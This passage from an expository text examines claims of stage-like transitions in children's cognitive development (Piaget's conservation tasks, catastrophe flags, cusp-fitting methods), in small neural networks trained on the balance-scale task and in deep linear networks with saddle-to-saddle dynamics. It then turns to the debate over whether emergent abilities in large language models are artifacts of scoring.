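The ranking overrates anomalous variance, because the Rasch model also predicts it for a test with right-or-wrong items. If a child has probability P of solving each of six equally difficult items, the variance of the total is 6P(1 − P). This is 0.54 when P is 0.1, rises to 1.5 when P is 0.5, and returns to 0.54 when P is 0.9. A child who improves smoothly therefore has the most variable scores when P is 0.5. Van der Maas and Molenaar recognised that the variance of their scores depended on the scores themselves, and looked for other ways to measure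 instability.

### Eleven sessions in seven months

Piaget's interviews took too long to repeat every few weeks, so the researchers wrote a computer version in which a child compares glasses on a screen and presses one of three keys. The two main kinds of item are equality items, in which equal amounts end up at different heights, and inequality items, in which unequal amounts end up at the same height because the computer pours one of them into a glass of a different width. A child who looks only at height gets both kinds wrong, and a child who understands conservation gets both right. Easier items, in which height gives the correct answer, identify children who are guessing. In a separate group of 94 children, the computer test and the traditional interview classified 79 the same way, as conservers or nonconservers.

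The main study followed 101 children, aged six to ten at the start, in four parallel classes of one school. They took the test up to 11 times in seven months, although about a quarter of the sessions are missing. Van der Maas and Molenaar classed 42 children as nonconservers, who used the height rule at least once and never used the conserver's rule. They classed 20 as conservers, who used the conserver's rule at least once and never used the height rule. Another 31 used both rules and were classed as transitional. The remaining eight mostly guessed or followed irrelevant rules.

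Of the 31 transitional children, 24 showed a sharp rise in scores between two sessions about three weeks apart. One child switched during a pause of about 30 seconds within a session. The other 70 children's scores did not change significantly.

To measure how sharp the rise was, van der Maas and Molenaar aligned the children's records so that every child's transition fell at the same point. They then ran a regression with two predictors, a straight-line trend over sessions and a step that is 0 before the transition and 1 after it. Together they explained 88 percent of the variance. The *t* value, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, was 20.25 for the step and 1.57 for the trend. By convention, a value below about 2 is indistinguishable from chance. The step alone also did better than a flexible curve, a sixth-degree polynomial.

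Van der Maas and Molenaar concede that this does not prove a catastrophe, because a smooth acceleration lasting less than three weeks would look the same.

### How lining up records can make a step

Lining up the records helps because, without it, if several children jump at different times, their average rises gradually and hides every jump. But lining them up can also create a step in the average that appears in no child's record.

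Suppose the true ability of each of three children grows by one point per session, from 1 to 6. The test measures each child correctly except at two neighbouring sessions, where the score is first one point too low and then one point too high.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Session 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
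| Cara | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 6 |

The plain average climbs steadily. If we align the records on each child's largest rise and keep the two sessions before and the two after, Anna's scores become 1, 1, 4, 4; Ben's become 2, 2, 5, 5; and Cara's become 3, 3, 6, 6. Their average is 2, 2, 5, 5. A regression on these twelve scores estimates a step of three points and a trend with zero slope, although all three children grew steadily.

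Pure noise can do the same if the researcher also chooses which records to keep. If a coin toss decides whether a child passes or fails each of four sessions, 3 of the 16 possible records change from fail to pass once and stay there. When aligned at that change, those three records form a perfect step. With 11 sessions, only 10 of the 2,048 possible records follow this pattern, so noise alone is unlikely to have produced the 24 lasting rises.

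Steady growth throughout the seven months also explains the results poorly. In the imaginary data, the growth reappears further from the point of alignment, where the average goes from 1 at four sessions before the rise to 6 at four sessions after it. The real records cover 19 positions once lined up, and the trend still added little. A smooth rise over two or three sessions is harder to exclude, because choosing the largest increase would make such a rise look steeper than it was.

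The value of 20.25 is inflated. The regression tested the sharpness of 24 records that van der Maas and Molenaar had selected because they rose sharply. It also took each child's transition point from the same scores it analysed, without adjusting for the choice of those 24 points, and it treated 186 scores from 24 children as independent.

A better analysis would use some items to locate each child's transition and different items to measure the rise there. If the errors on the two sets were independent, the second set would show Anna, Ben and Cara rising by about one point at the chosen session, as at any other. The Amsterdam study had suitable data, because the children repeated four items at the end of each session and the repeats did not count towards the score. Since a bad day could affect both sets, the researchers would also need to simulate children who improve smoothly, with the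 same sessions and the same error rate. Selecting and aligning the simulated records in the same way would show how large a *t* value smooth growth can produce.

### Three measures of instability

Van der Maas and Molenaar tried three substitutes for ordinary variance. The first was how often a child answered a repeated item differently. Transitional children were inconsistent, but children in the guessing group were more inconsistent. The second was how often a child switched strategies, which did not distinguish the transitional children either.

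The third measure, the use of unusual rules, was more successful. Some children answered "equal" on every item, even the inequality items. Transitional children produced 15 of the 27 instances, more than their share of the sessions would predict (p = 0.01), and seven of them answered this way just before they began to conserve. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggest that these children had discovered that pouring preserves equality and applied this too widely.

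That appealing picture of a child building a new idea supports Piaget more than it supports the cusp. A child who always answers "equal" gets three of the six main items right. This score is in the middle of the scale, where a transitional child cannot stay under the cusp model. The rule also wasn't unique to transitional children, accounting for 6.0 percent of their response patterns and 5.1 percent of those in the guessing group. Van der Maas and Molenaar doubt whether it counts as anomalous variance.

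### Rolling and unrolling the clay

To test for hysteresis, they varied the misleading cue directly. An experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10 centimetres long, then 20, 40 and 80, and then shortened it through the same lengths. At each length, the child compared the sausage's weight with that of an unchanged ball. If there is hysteresis, a child's judgment should change at a greater length when the sausage is being lengthened than when it is being shortened.

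Of 65 children, 43 answered correctly throughout and four gave the same wrong answer throughout. Eight of the other 18 produced 11 sequences, some of them in repeat tests, that van der Maas and Molenaar classify as hysteresis or a single jump. In eight of these sequences, the judgment changed once as the length increased and once as it decreased. The cusp predicts a lag, with the change coming at a greater length on the way up than on the way down. Only two of the eight sequences show this lag. Five show the reverse, and in one the judgment changed at the same length both ways.

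Children might change their answers early on the way back because they have learned what is coming, as Stewart and Peregoy's students did with the drawings of a face and a kneeling woman. With so few sequences and such large steps between lengths, careless answers are just as plausible an explanation. Van der Maas and Molenaar call the result inconclusive but promising. "Promising" is too generous, because more of the sequences contradict the predicted lag than show it.

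A computer version with liquid, given to 80 children from the main study, produced four hysteresis patterns and two single jumps. One child answered as a nonconserver until the hysteresis test and as a conserver in every later session, so the test itself may have taught the child to conserve.

Later experiments on perception dealt better with the possibility that people appear to show hysteresis only because they report changes late. People who see lights flashing at the corners of a rectangle perceive either vertical or horizontal motion, depending on the rectangle's proportions. *Complex systems research in Psychology* describes how Annemie Ploeger and colleagues had viewers respond only after each trial and varied how far the proportions changed during it. They could then work out where perception had changed without relying on reaction times, and they still found hysteresis.

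### Fitting a cusp to data

Each flag tests a separate consequence of a cusp. Statisticians have also tried to fit the whole cusp surface to measurements of the state and the controls. As of 1995, van der Maas and Molenaar had not yet done this for conservation. Ordinary regression cannot fit the surface because it predicts only one value for each setting of the controls.

Loren Cobb's method adds random noise to the motion of the state. The state then has a probability density

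f(x) = C · e^(−V(x)/s),

where V is the cusp potential, s is the strength of the noise and C makes the total probability 1. At a = 3 and b = 0, with s = 1, the density at either minimum is about 9.5 times the density at the unstable point between them. A score in the gap therefore counts against the model. The researcher writes x, a and b as weighted sums of measured quantities, and a computer searches for the weights that make the observed data most probable.

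The GEMCAT method, which Terence Oliva and colleagues published in 1987, instead makes x³ − ax − b as close to zero as possible across all observations. But this expression is also zero at unstable resting points. At a = 3 and b = 0, for example, a score of 0 counts as a perfect fit, although no real system would stay there. *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R* (Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2009) notes that 11 of the 50 artificial cases used to demonstrate GEMCAT were unstable points.

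Stephen Guastello's method has a different fault, which is that its fit can improve as the measurements get worse. The method measures each person twice and uses the first score, its powers and the control variables to predict the change between the two scores. If nobody changes but the test has random error, people who were lucky the first time will tend to score lower the second time, so the first score predicts the "change". When error makes up a tenth of the variance in scores, the first score explains 5 percent of the variance in the change. This rises to 40 percent when error makes up four-fifths of the variance in scores, and to 50 percent when the scores are pure noise.

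In *An Examination of Least-Squares Regression Modeling of Catastrophe Theory*, Alexander, Herbert and colleagues (1992) used computer-generated data to show that the method could not adequately distinguish a true catastrophe from a straight-line relationship. Guastello replied the same year with an example in which random numbers gave a fit of 55 percent, and concluded that the numbers conformed to a catastrophe. Grasman and colleagues call this reading misguided, and it is hard to see what data could fail a test that random numbers pass.

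These objections do not defeat Cobb's method, but it has other limits. It assumes independent observations, so it suits a survey of many children better than repeated tests of one child. Its results also depend on the scale of measurement. Compressing the two ends of a scale can turn one broad peak in the distribution of scores into two, even though the compressed and uncompressed versions are equivalent under Thom's theorem.

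In 1970 Peter Bentler published the scores of 560 children between four and eight on a 12-item conservation test. The scores have two peaks, and a larger share of older children score near the upper one. A cusp model fits the scores best when age affects only the normal variable, moving children from one state to the other without changing how far apart the states are.

### A cusp against a steep curve

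Beating a straight line is a low standard for a cusp. Pascal Hartelman therefore proposed a tougher rival, which Grasman and colleagues built into their software, a logistic curve of the form

y = 1/(1 + e^(−b/a²)).

As *a* approaches zero, the curve becomes as steep as needed to fit the data, but it never has two values for the same controls. The software compares the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each fitted parameter to a measure of the model's misfit, so a lower BIC is better.

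Their main example uses attitude data from 1,387 Dutch survey responses, in which people rated the statement that the government should force companies to let workers share in profits as much as shareholders do. Political orientation served mainly as the normal variable and political involvement as the splitting variable. The cusp model had by far the lowest BIC (lower is better), at 3,660.4, compared with 3,985.9 for the logistic curve and 4,018.5 for a straight-line model.

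In a second example, Grasman and colleagues generated 50 cases from a known cusp. The logistic curve explained 85 percent of the variance and the cusp only 78 percent, so a researcher relying on explained variance would have picked the wrong model. Comparing the models by BIC correctly identified the cusp.

Savage's objection about missing variables can still apply when the cusp fits better than the logistic curve. The logistic model expects people with the same orientation and involvement to scatter around one answer. If they split into two groups because some own shares and others do not, the cusp will fit better even though nobody's attitude has two stable states. Comparing the cusp with a model of two groups, each responding smoothly, would be a stricter test. Grasman and colleagues do not regard a good fit as definite evidence of a transition. They also want to see the flags and a theory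 that explains why the system should follow a potential.

### Flags without a discontinuity

In *Recursive estimation in nonlinear dynamics*, written in the late 1990s, Molenaar, Newell and colleagues said that the mathematics of stage transitions had "definitively settled" the controversy over the explanatory value of Piaget's theory. They also noted that Thom and Piaget had both drawn on Waddington. The mathematics shows that a system can pass through distinct stages while changing smoothly underneath, but it cannot show that children are such systems. The 1995 chapter had been far more careful on that point.

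The strongest challenge came from another of Piaget's tasks, in which children predict which side of a balance scale will go down. Children using Rule I consider only the weights, while those using Rule II also consider the distances from the pivot, but only when the weights are equal. Brenda Jansen and van der Maas looked for catastrophe flags in the change from Rule I to Rule II by systematically varying the distance, and reported hysteresis in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001).

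In 2009 Schapiro and McClelland reproduced the flags in those data with an artificial neural network whose underlying processes are continuous. They had extended an earlier network by making its processing variable and letting it keep learning from its own answers during the test. This continued learning can produce hysteresis without two pre-existing stable states, because a learner that strengthens each answer it gives will tend to repeat that answer after the problem has changed, and so lag in both directions. In an honours thesis on the model, Schapiro concluded that the change from Rule I to Rule II is typically continuous, but acknowledged that a few children made larger changes than the network usually does.

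This weakens even the flag that van der Maas and Molenaar considered certainly unique to catastrophes. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by inserting unrelated tasks between the balance problems, or by starting different children at different distances, and checking whether the lag depends on how many times a child has just given the same answer.

Psychologists still disagree. In 2024, van der Maas argued that combining the flags with Cobb's method avoids much of the old criticism of catastrophe theory. The same year, in *Not stages, but variability ranges*, ten Den, De Jonge-Hoekstra and van Dijk shifted the emphasis to how much a child's performance varies. They planned to follow children for three years from the age of five, adding daily measurements to half-yearly ones. Daily measurements could show whether children pass through intermediate scores during what looks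 like a jump when they are tested every three weeks, and whether they stay at those scores.

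## Stages in small networks: a failed test and a derivation

Claims about stages are easier to check in neural networks than in children. A researcher can test a network after every round of training and inspect every connection inside it, whereas even daily tests of a child would miss much of what the child learns between them. In 1989 the American psychologist James McClelland trained a small network on the balance-scale task, and its errors seemed to follow the same sequence of rules as children's.

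### A network that learns to balance

*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes the network in full. Each problem shows a scale with one to five weights on each side, one to five steps from the pivot. The network has 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights and each distance on each side, so nothing in the input indicates that three lies between two and four. Two hidden units receive only the weight information, and two receive only the distance information. All four feed two output units, one for each side of the scale. If one output exceeds the other by more than a third, the researchers record its side as going down. Otherwise they record "balance".

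The psychologist Robert Siegler had described children's progress on this task as a sequence of four rules. Under Rule I, children consider only the weights. Under Rule II, they also consider the distances, but only if the weights are equal. Under Rule III, they always consider both but guess when the two conflict. Under Rule IV, they correctly multiply weight by distance.

McClelland and Jenkins trained the network on all 625 possible problems, but repeated those with equal distances five or ten times so that it could learn more about weight. After every 100 training problems, they tested it on 24. At first it answered "balance" to everything. From then on, its answers fitted one of Siegler's rules in 85 percent of the tests, compared with about 90 percent for children. It usually went through the rules in the right order, though it never settled into Rule IV.

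Some of this order came from the design. McClelland and Jenkins say that the extra practice with weight and the separate hidden units were both crucial, and that the stages are much less clear without the separate units. The scoring also sharpened the boundaries between stages. If the influence of distance grows slowly and the gap between the outputs on one problem widens from 0.30 to 0.36, the recorded answer switches from "balance" to "left side down", although the network has hardly changed.

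In another experiment, McClelland and Jenkins gave the network extra training on problems where weight and distance conflict, once early in the Rule I period and once late in it. The early network got worse until its answers were random, whereas the late network reached Rule II after a single pass through the problems. The network's connections for distance had been growing throughout the Rule I period, but were still too weak to change its answers. Siegler had found a similar difference between five- and eight-year-olds who all used Rule I.

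### The 1996 test

In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) repeated the simulation and tested it with catastrophe flags. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that networks of this kind could not reproduce the positive results of similar tests on children.

Gobet's *Simulations of Stagewise Development with a Symbolic Architecture* reports that a network's change from Rule I to Rule II was tested for three flags: two-humped scores, a gap between the humps, and a sudden jump. The network showed none of them. As in the tests on children, their absence can count against a transition.

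How much this result counts depends on the power of the test. Gobet applied the same three criteria to a program that learns by adding branches to a decision tree, and the program failed them too. To look for a jump, Gobet aligned four runs at their transitions and fitted a straight-line trend and a step, an approach similar to that of Raijmakers and colleagues. Neither the trend nor the step was statistically significant. A test that fails to detect even gradual improvement is unlikely to detect a jump. The program also learns in discrete steps, so failing the three criteria does not show that a learner changes gradually inside.

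Schapiro and McClelland later obtained a different result with the original network. They trained it ten times and pooled 560 test sessions from before, during and after the transition. The scores formed two clear humps. Their training schedule and test problems differed from those used in 1996, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The choice of sessions also matters, because including more from before and after the transition makes the humps larger.

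None of the 560 sessions showed hysteresis, and none could have, because Schapiro and McClelland froze the connections during each test. The network therefore gave the same answer to a problem whether the previous problems had been easier or harder. A hysteresis test on a frozen network of this kind provides no evidence about how its connections changed during training.

### Rules or associations

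In a second experiment, Raijmakers and colleagues examined whether such networks learn anything like a rule. *An Experimental Test of Rule-like Network Performance* (Raijmakers and Molenaar, 1996) describes the method. For example, a learner sees two pairs of objects, a black circle with a white triangle and a black triangle with a white circle, and learns to choose the black object in each pair. The experimenter then changes the correct answers without warning. In a *reversal shift*, white becomes correct. In an *extradimensional shift*, the correct choice depends on shape instead of colour, so that triangles, for instance, become correct.

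A learner who has memorised the right choice in each pair must change both choices after a reversal. After the extradimensional shift only one choice changes, because the black triangle is still correct. The reversal is easier for a learner who has learned that colour matters, since they only have to choose white instead of black. Animals learn the extradimensional shift faster, and people older than about six learn the reversal faster.

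Most of the networks learned the extradimensional shift faster, as animals do. One design learned both shifts equally fast, but its trial-by-trial errors matched those of four-year-olds and the predictions of simple association. In a variant, the researchers reversed the correct answer for only one pair, then tested both pairs. The networks mostly kept their old choice in the other pair, as rats do, and longer training made this more common.

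This result concerns what the networks learned, not how abruptly they learned it, since a network could memorise associations in sudden steps or acquire a rule gradually. Raijmakers and Molenaar also note that the way they presented the objects involved almost no extraction of features such as colour, so a different input code might change the outcome.

### Replies and an alternative

In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007) studied networks that add hidden units as they learn. They analysed the networks' answers with *latent class analysis*, a statistical method that sorts patterns of responses into a limited number of groups. The networks acquired some of the rules that people use, but also rules that nobody had seen before. They apparently could not learn to multiply weight by distance.

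Schapiro and McClelland object that latent class analysis assumes separate groups, and that its results can change with the constraints the analyst chooses. The objection is sound with regard to stages, because the method returns groups whether or not they exist. But it does not explain why the networks acquired rules that people do not use.

Schapiro and McClelland responded to the 1996 test with the self-adjusting network mentioned earlier. They gave the weight units and the distance units a *gain* each, a number that multiplies the input to those units and represents attention. After each answer, the program changed the gains to move the outputs closer to that answer. For example, if the outputs were 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right, it recorded "left side down" and adjusted the gains to bring the outputs nearer to 1 and 0. Schapiro and McClelland also added random noise.

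With these changes, the network showed hysteresis in 2.0 percent of 1,680 sessions, compared with 2.2 percent of the 314 children in Jansen and van der Maas's experiment. Another 5.2 percent of sessions and 8.3 percent of children switched to the right answer as the difference in distance grew and did not switch back. Neither the children nor the network showed divergence.

The match is weaker for large changes. A short test came before and after the hysteresis series, and on it Rule I earned one point and Rule II earned four. Of the children who began with one point and improved, 43 percent reached at least four points, while 11 percent of comparable network sessions did. Increasing the noise did not make these large improvements more common.

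Schapiro and McClelland's mechanism also contains a threshold. The program counts an output just above two-thirds as that side going down and pushes it up, but counts an output just below two-thirds as "balance" and pushes it down towards a half. Two nearly identical networks given the same problem repeatedly can therefore diverge, so the simulation does not show that hysteresis can arise without a threshold.

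In *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) instead started from a network with real bifurcations. The network sorts inputs into categories using a layer of 25 units that excite their neighbours and inhibit units further away. The control variable is the range of the inhibition. As this range grew from 0.7 to 10, the number of units active at once fell from 12 to none, with bifurcations along the way. With a range of 1.3, six or seven units were active for each input, and similar inputs shared some of them. With a long enough range, a single unit represented each category.

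In this network, activity settles quickly while the experimenter holds the range of inhibition fixed, which gives the separation of fast and slow variables that Thom's theory requires. But Raijmakers and Molenaar set the range by hand instead of letting it develop, and the network did not learn the balance scale. They acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to make a network learn a realistic developmental task through a bifurcation, because bifurcations involve instability. They also knew of no network model of a developmental transition that included a bifurcation.

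### Stages from an equation

McClelland and Jenkins had explained in words why their network learned slowly at first and then faster. Training changes each connection in proportion to its effect on the error. A connection into a hidden unit has little effect while the connections out of that unit are weak, and the connections out of the unit learn little while those into it are still random.

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived an equation for this process in deep linear networks, which have at least two layers of weights and units that only add up their weighted inputs. A single layer could compute the same outputs, but a deep linear network learns along a different path because its layers multiply one another's effects.

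Saxe and colleagues split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. If the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, a strong pattern might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. For each pattern, let *a* be the strength of the connection into the hidden layer and *b* the strength of the connection out of it. The product u = ab is the amount of the pattern that the network has learned, and the pattern adds ½(s − ab)² to the loss. With s = 1, this is the two-weight network discussed earlier. Gradient descent gives

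τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the step size. If *a* and *b* start equal they stay equal, and their product obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow when *u* is near zero, fastest at s/2, and slow again near *s*. To solve the equation, divide by u(s − u), which splits into two simple fractions, and integrate:

ln[u/(s − u)] = ln[u₀/(s − u₀)] + 2st/τ,

where u₀ is the value of *u* at the start. The left-hand side rises in a straight line throughout training. On that scale, learning has no stages at all.

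Suppose a network learns two patterns, with s = 4 and s = 1, both starting at u = 0.001. Each pattern is half learned when u = s/2, which the solution reaches at time (τ/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes (τ/2s) ln 81, whatever the starting value. In the last row of the table, the weaker pattern starts from a value a thousand times smaller. The last column gives the width of the rise on a logarithmic time axis, where one decade is a tenfold increase in time.

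| Strength *s* | Starting value of *u* | Half learned at | Rise from 10% to 90% | Width of rise on a log axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 1.04τ | 0.55τ | 0.24 decades |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45τ | 2.20τ | 0.29 decades |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6.91τ | 2.20τ | 0.14 decades |

The loss starts at about 8.5, drops towards 0.5 as the network learns the stronger pattern, levels off, and then drops towards zero. An observer could easily describe two stages with a transition between them.

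The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs, very small steps, and starting weights that are balanced between the layers and already aligned with the patterns. Saxe and colleagues found that the solution was still a reasonable approximation in simulations that started from small random weights. A network with S-shaped units behaved similarly on the same task, but they warn that this similarity probably depends on the problem and that the solution should become less accurate once such a network becomes strongly nonlinear.

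### Flags without a bifurcation

Everything in this example is known, so it is a good check on the flags. The curve is smooth. The data and settings never change, so no control variable moves. For each pattern, u = 0 is an unstable resting point and u = s a stable one throughout training, so no resting state vanishes. Saxe and colleagues note that the full loss has saddles but no local minima other than the global ones.

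Some catastrophe flags still appear. If we sample the weaker pattern at random times between 0 and 7τ, about 69 percent of the values lie in the top or bottom tenth of the range, so the distribution has two humps. Variance between runs also peaks during the change. A run that starts at u = 0.0005 and one that starts at 0.002 are both close to 0 early and close to 1 at the end, but at 3.45τ the first has reached 0.33 and the second 0.67.

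Testing for hysteresis works better. If an experimenter slowly raises *s* from 1 to 4 after training and slowly lowers it again, *u* follows *s* in both directions without a jump, which correctly indicates that there is no bifurcation in that range.

### Starting scale and the time axis

Dividing the starting value by 1,000 delays the weaker pattern by 3.45τ and the stronger one by 0.86τ. The plateau between them, measured from when the stronger pattern is 90 percent learned to when the weaker one is 10 percent learned, grows from about 1.0τ to 3.6τ. Neither rise becomes faster, but both look more abrupt beside the longer plateau.

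An extra layer of weights makes the effect much stronger. Saxe and colleagues' equation for deeper networks becomes τ du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). For s = 1, the pattern is 10 percent learned after about 8τ if u starts at 0.001 and after about 98τ if u starts at 0.000001. In both cases, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 2τ.

Researchers can test whether a sudden improvement is an escape from a saddle by varying the size of the starting weights. In the two-layer case, smaller starting weights should delay an escape by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the reduction factor, without changing its duration. If instead the improvement happens because a changing dataset removes a resting state, as at a fold, its timing should depend mainly on the data.

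The network also makes progress during plateaus, when the loss barely changes. Early in training, the weaker pattern doubles about every 0.35τ. When *u* grows from 0.001 to 0.01, the network completes a third of the growth it needs on a logarithmic scale, but that pattern's loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.490. Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss the rise, because the weaker pattern takes only 2.9τ to go from 5 to 95 percent learned. If checkpoints are 3τ apart, one could show almost none of the pattern learned and the next almost all of it.

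On a linear time axis, the stronger pattern rises four times as quickly as the weaker one, but on a logarithmic axis the two rises have nearly the same width. If the weaker pattern starts from 0.000001, its rise still takes 2.20τ but is half as wide on the logarithmic axis, because it happens later and that axis compresses later times.

A logarithmic time axis can even create a plateau. A linear network with a single layer of weights, starting from zero, learns a pattern according to u = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so it learns fastest at the first step and slows from then on. But on a logarithmic axis from 0.001τ to 10τ, the curve stays below 1 percent of its final value for the first quarter of the plot, then climbs and levels off in an S shape. A claim of sudden learning therefore needs a plot on an ordinary time axis, or at least the times at which the rise began and ended.

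### From saddle to saddle

With several patterns, training starts near a saddle where the network has learned nothing, then moves to one where it has learned only the strongest pattern, and so on. Researchers call this *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) examines this process as the starting scale shrinks towards zero. The weights first align with the patterns, then the network learns their strengths one after another. It stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, while each move to the next saddle takes a roughly fixed time.

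If we divide time by that logarithm, the moves become steeper as the starting scale shrinks, and the curve becomes an exact staircase in the limit. A pattern of strength *s* then appears at rescaled time 1/(2*s*), which is 0.125 for *s* = 4 and 0.5 for *s* = 1. As with phase transitions in physics, the change is perfectly abrupt only in a limit that no real system reaches.

The random batches used in ordinary training add noise to this process. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that this noise does not fundamentally alter the sequence. Their derivation assumes aligned and balanced weights, though in experiments the results held qualitatively without either assumption. They also proved that the random movement along a pattern is greatest before the network has completely learned that pattern.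 A peak in variance can therefore indicate that learning is under way, but here too the peak occurs without a bifurcation.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the theory beyond linear networks. Its framework covers fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image) and networks with attention, the mechanism that lets language models combine information from different tokens. In this account, networks progress from simple solutions, which need few hidden neurons, filters or attention heads, to more complex ones.

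In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied deep networks whose units output zero for any negative input. They proved that when such a network starts from small weights, the best direction of escape from the first saddle is biased towards a single pattern in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the strongest component of the weights is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so the guaranteed factor is only 2 in the sixteenth layer. The proof covers the first escape and does not show that a series of further saddles follows, although experimenters have observed several plateaus in networks of this type.

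*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data. It calls the whole course of training an open problem, especially in deeper networks. Ersoy and colleagues' proposal that saddles govern phase transitions in deep networks in general is therefore a hypothesis to test in each case.

The size of the starting weights is an obvious first check. In the two-layer equation, a pattern that starts at half its final strength or more is learned fastest at the start and then more and more slowly. Saxe and colleagues recommended large starting strengths because they make deep networks train faster, so a network set up to learn quickly may never come close enough to a saddle to show a plateau.

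## Sudden abilities and delayed generalization: what the choice of measure does

In Saxe and colleagues' equation, a plot of ln[u/(s − u)] shows steady learning, while a plot of u shows a plateau followed by a steep rise. Because the equation is known, there is no need to argue about which plot is right. No such equation is known for large language models, and since 2022 researchers have argued about whether the models gain abilities suddenly or only seem to because of how people score their answers.

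Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted each model's test score against the computation used to train it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, scores stayed close to zero until model size reached 13 billion weights for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues called such a change a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Their use of the term fits the loosest of the five meanings, a fast change in some score, and the change occurs between separately trained models rather than during one model's training.

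Model size is also an imperfect control variable. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain the difference, and they do not claim that any ability requires a particular size.

### Twenty tokens, all correct

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose the correct answer is 20 tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right, a rule called *exact match*. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

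| Chance of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.0008 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising p from 0.70 to 0.80 removes two wrong tokens from the average answer but hardly changes the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes slightly fewer wrong tokens but increases the score by 70 percentage points. A short test exaggerates this contrast. On 100 questions, a model with p = 0.70 has a 92 percent chance of scoring zero, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

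Schaeffer and colleagues connect p with model size by assuming that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of weights, as it does in many measurements. Since p = e^(−loss), the chance of an exact match is e^(−20 × loss). This formula treats a model's errors as independent, which they acknowledge is not really true.

This formula explains less about multiple-choice tests. A model gets credit for a question when the right option has the highest probability, so with two options its score on that question can change from 0 to 1 as that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. But a test score averages many questions, and if their scores change at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. A jump in the average requires many of them to change at about the same model size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

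### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose suddenly with model size. When the researchers scored the same answers by *edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

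These results support the explanation in the case of arithmetic, although the curve described as smooth rests on only four models. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, and a jump within the 26-fold gap between the last two would be hard to distinguish from a steady climb.

For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent were measured by exact match or multiple-choice grading. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use those two scores, since most of the claims will involve the most common scores whatever the cause. In a more direct comparison, which kept the tests fixed, LaMDA's sudden gains under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities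 a model gives to the options.

The researchers also created jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell steadily with network size. When they instead counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" seemed to appear suddenly in the same results.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that anyone who searches enough combinations of task, score and model family will find some jumps by chance. It puts the number of combinations in BIG-Bench at about a million. Its own figures of 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families multiply to only 88,000, but the warning holds at either number.

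The paper argues that some claimed emergent abilities are not real, but despite its title, it does not deny that language models can have such abilities. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They reported that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answer fell while accuracy stayed flat, but they thought scoring could not fully explain the jumps in performance, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks.

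Exact match is sometimes the right score, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A model's usefulness can therefore rise as steeply as its exact-match curve, even if nothing changed suddenly inside the model. Smoother scores have proved useful for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments with 25 training datasets in which scores based on likelihood made five standard tests more than 80 percent predictable from 0.01 percent of the final computation.

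### A threshold under smooth scores

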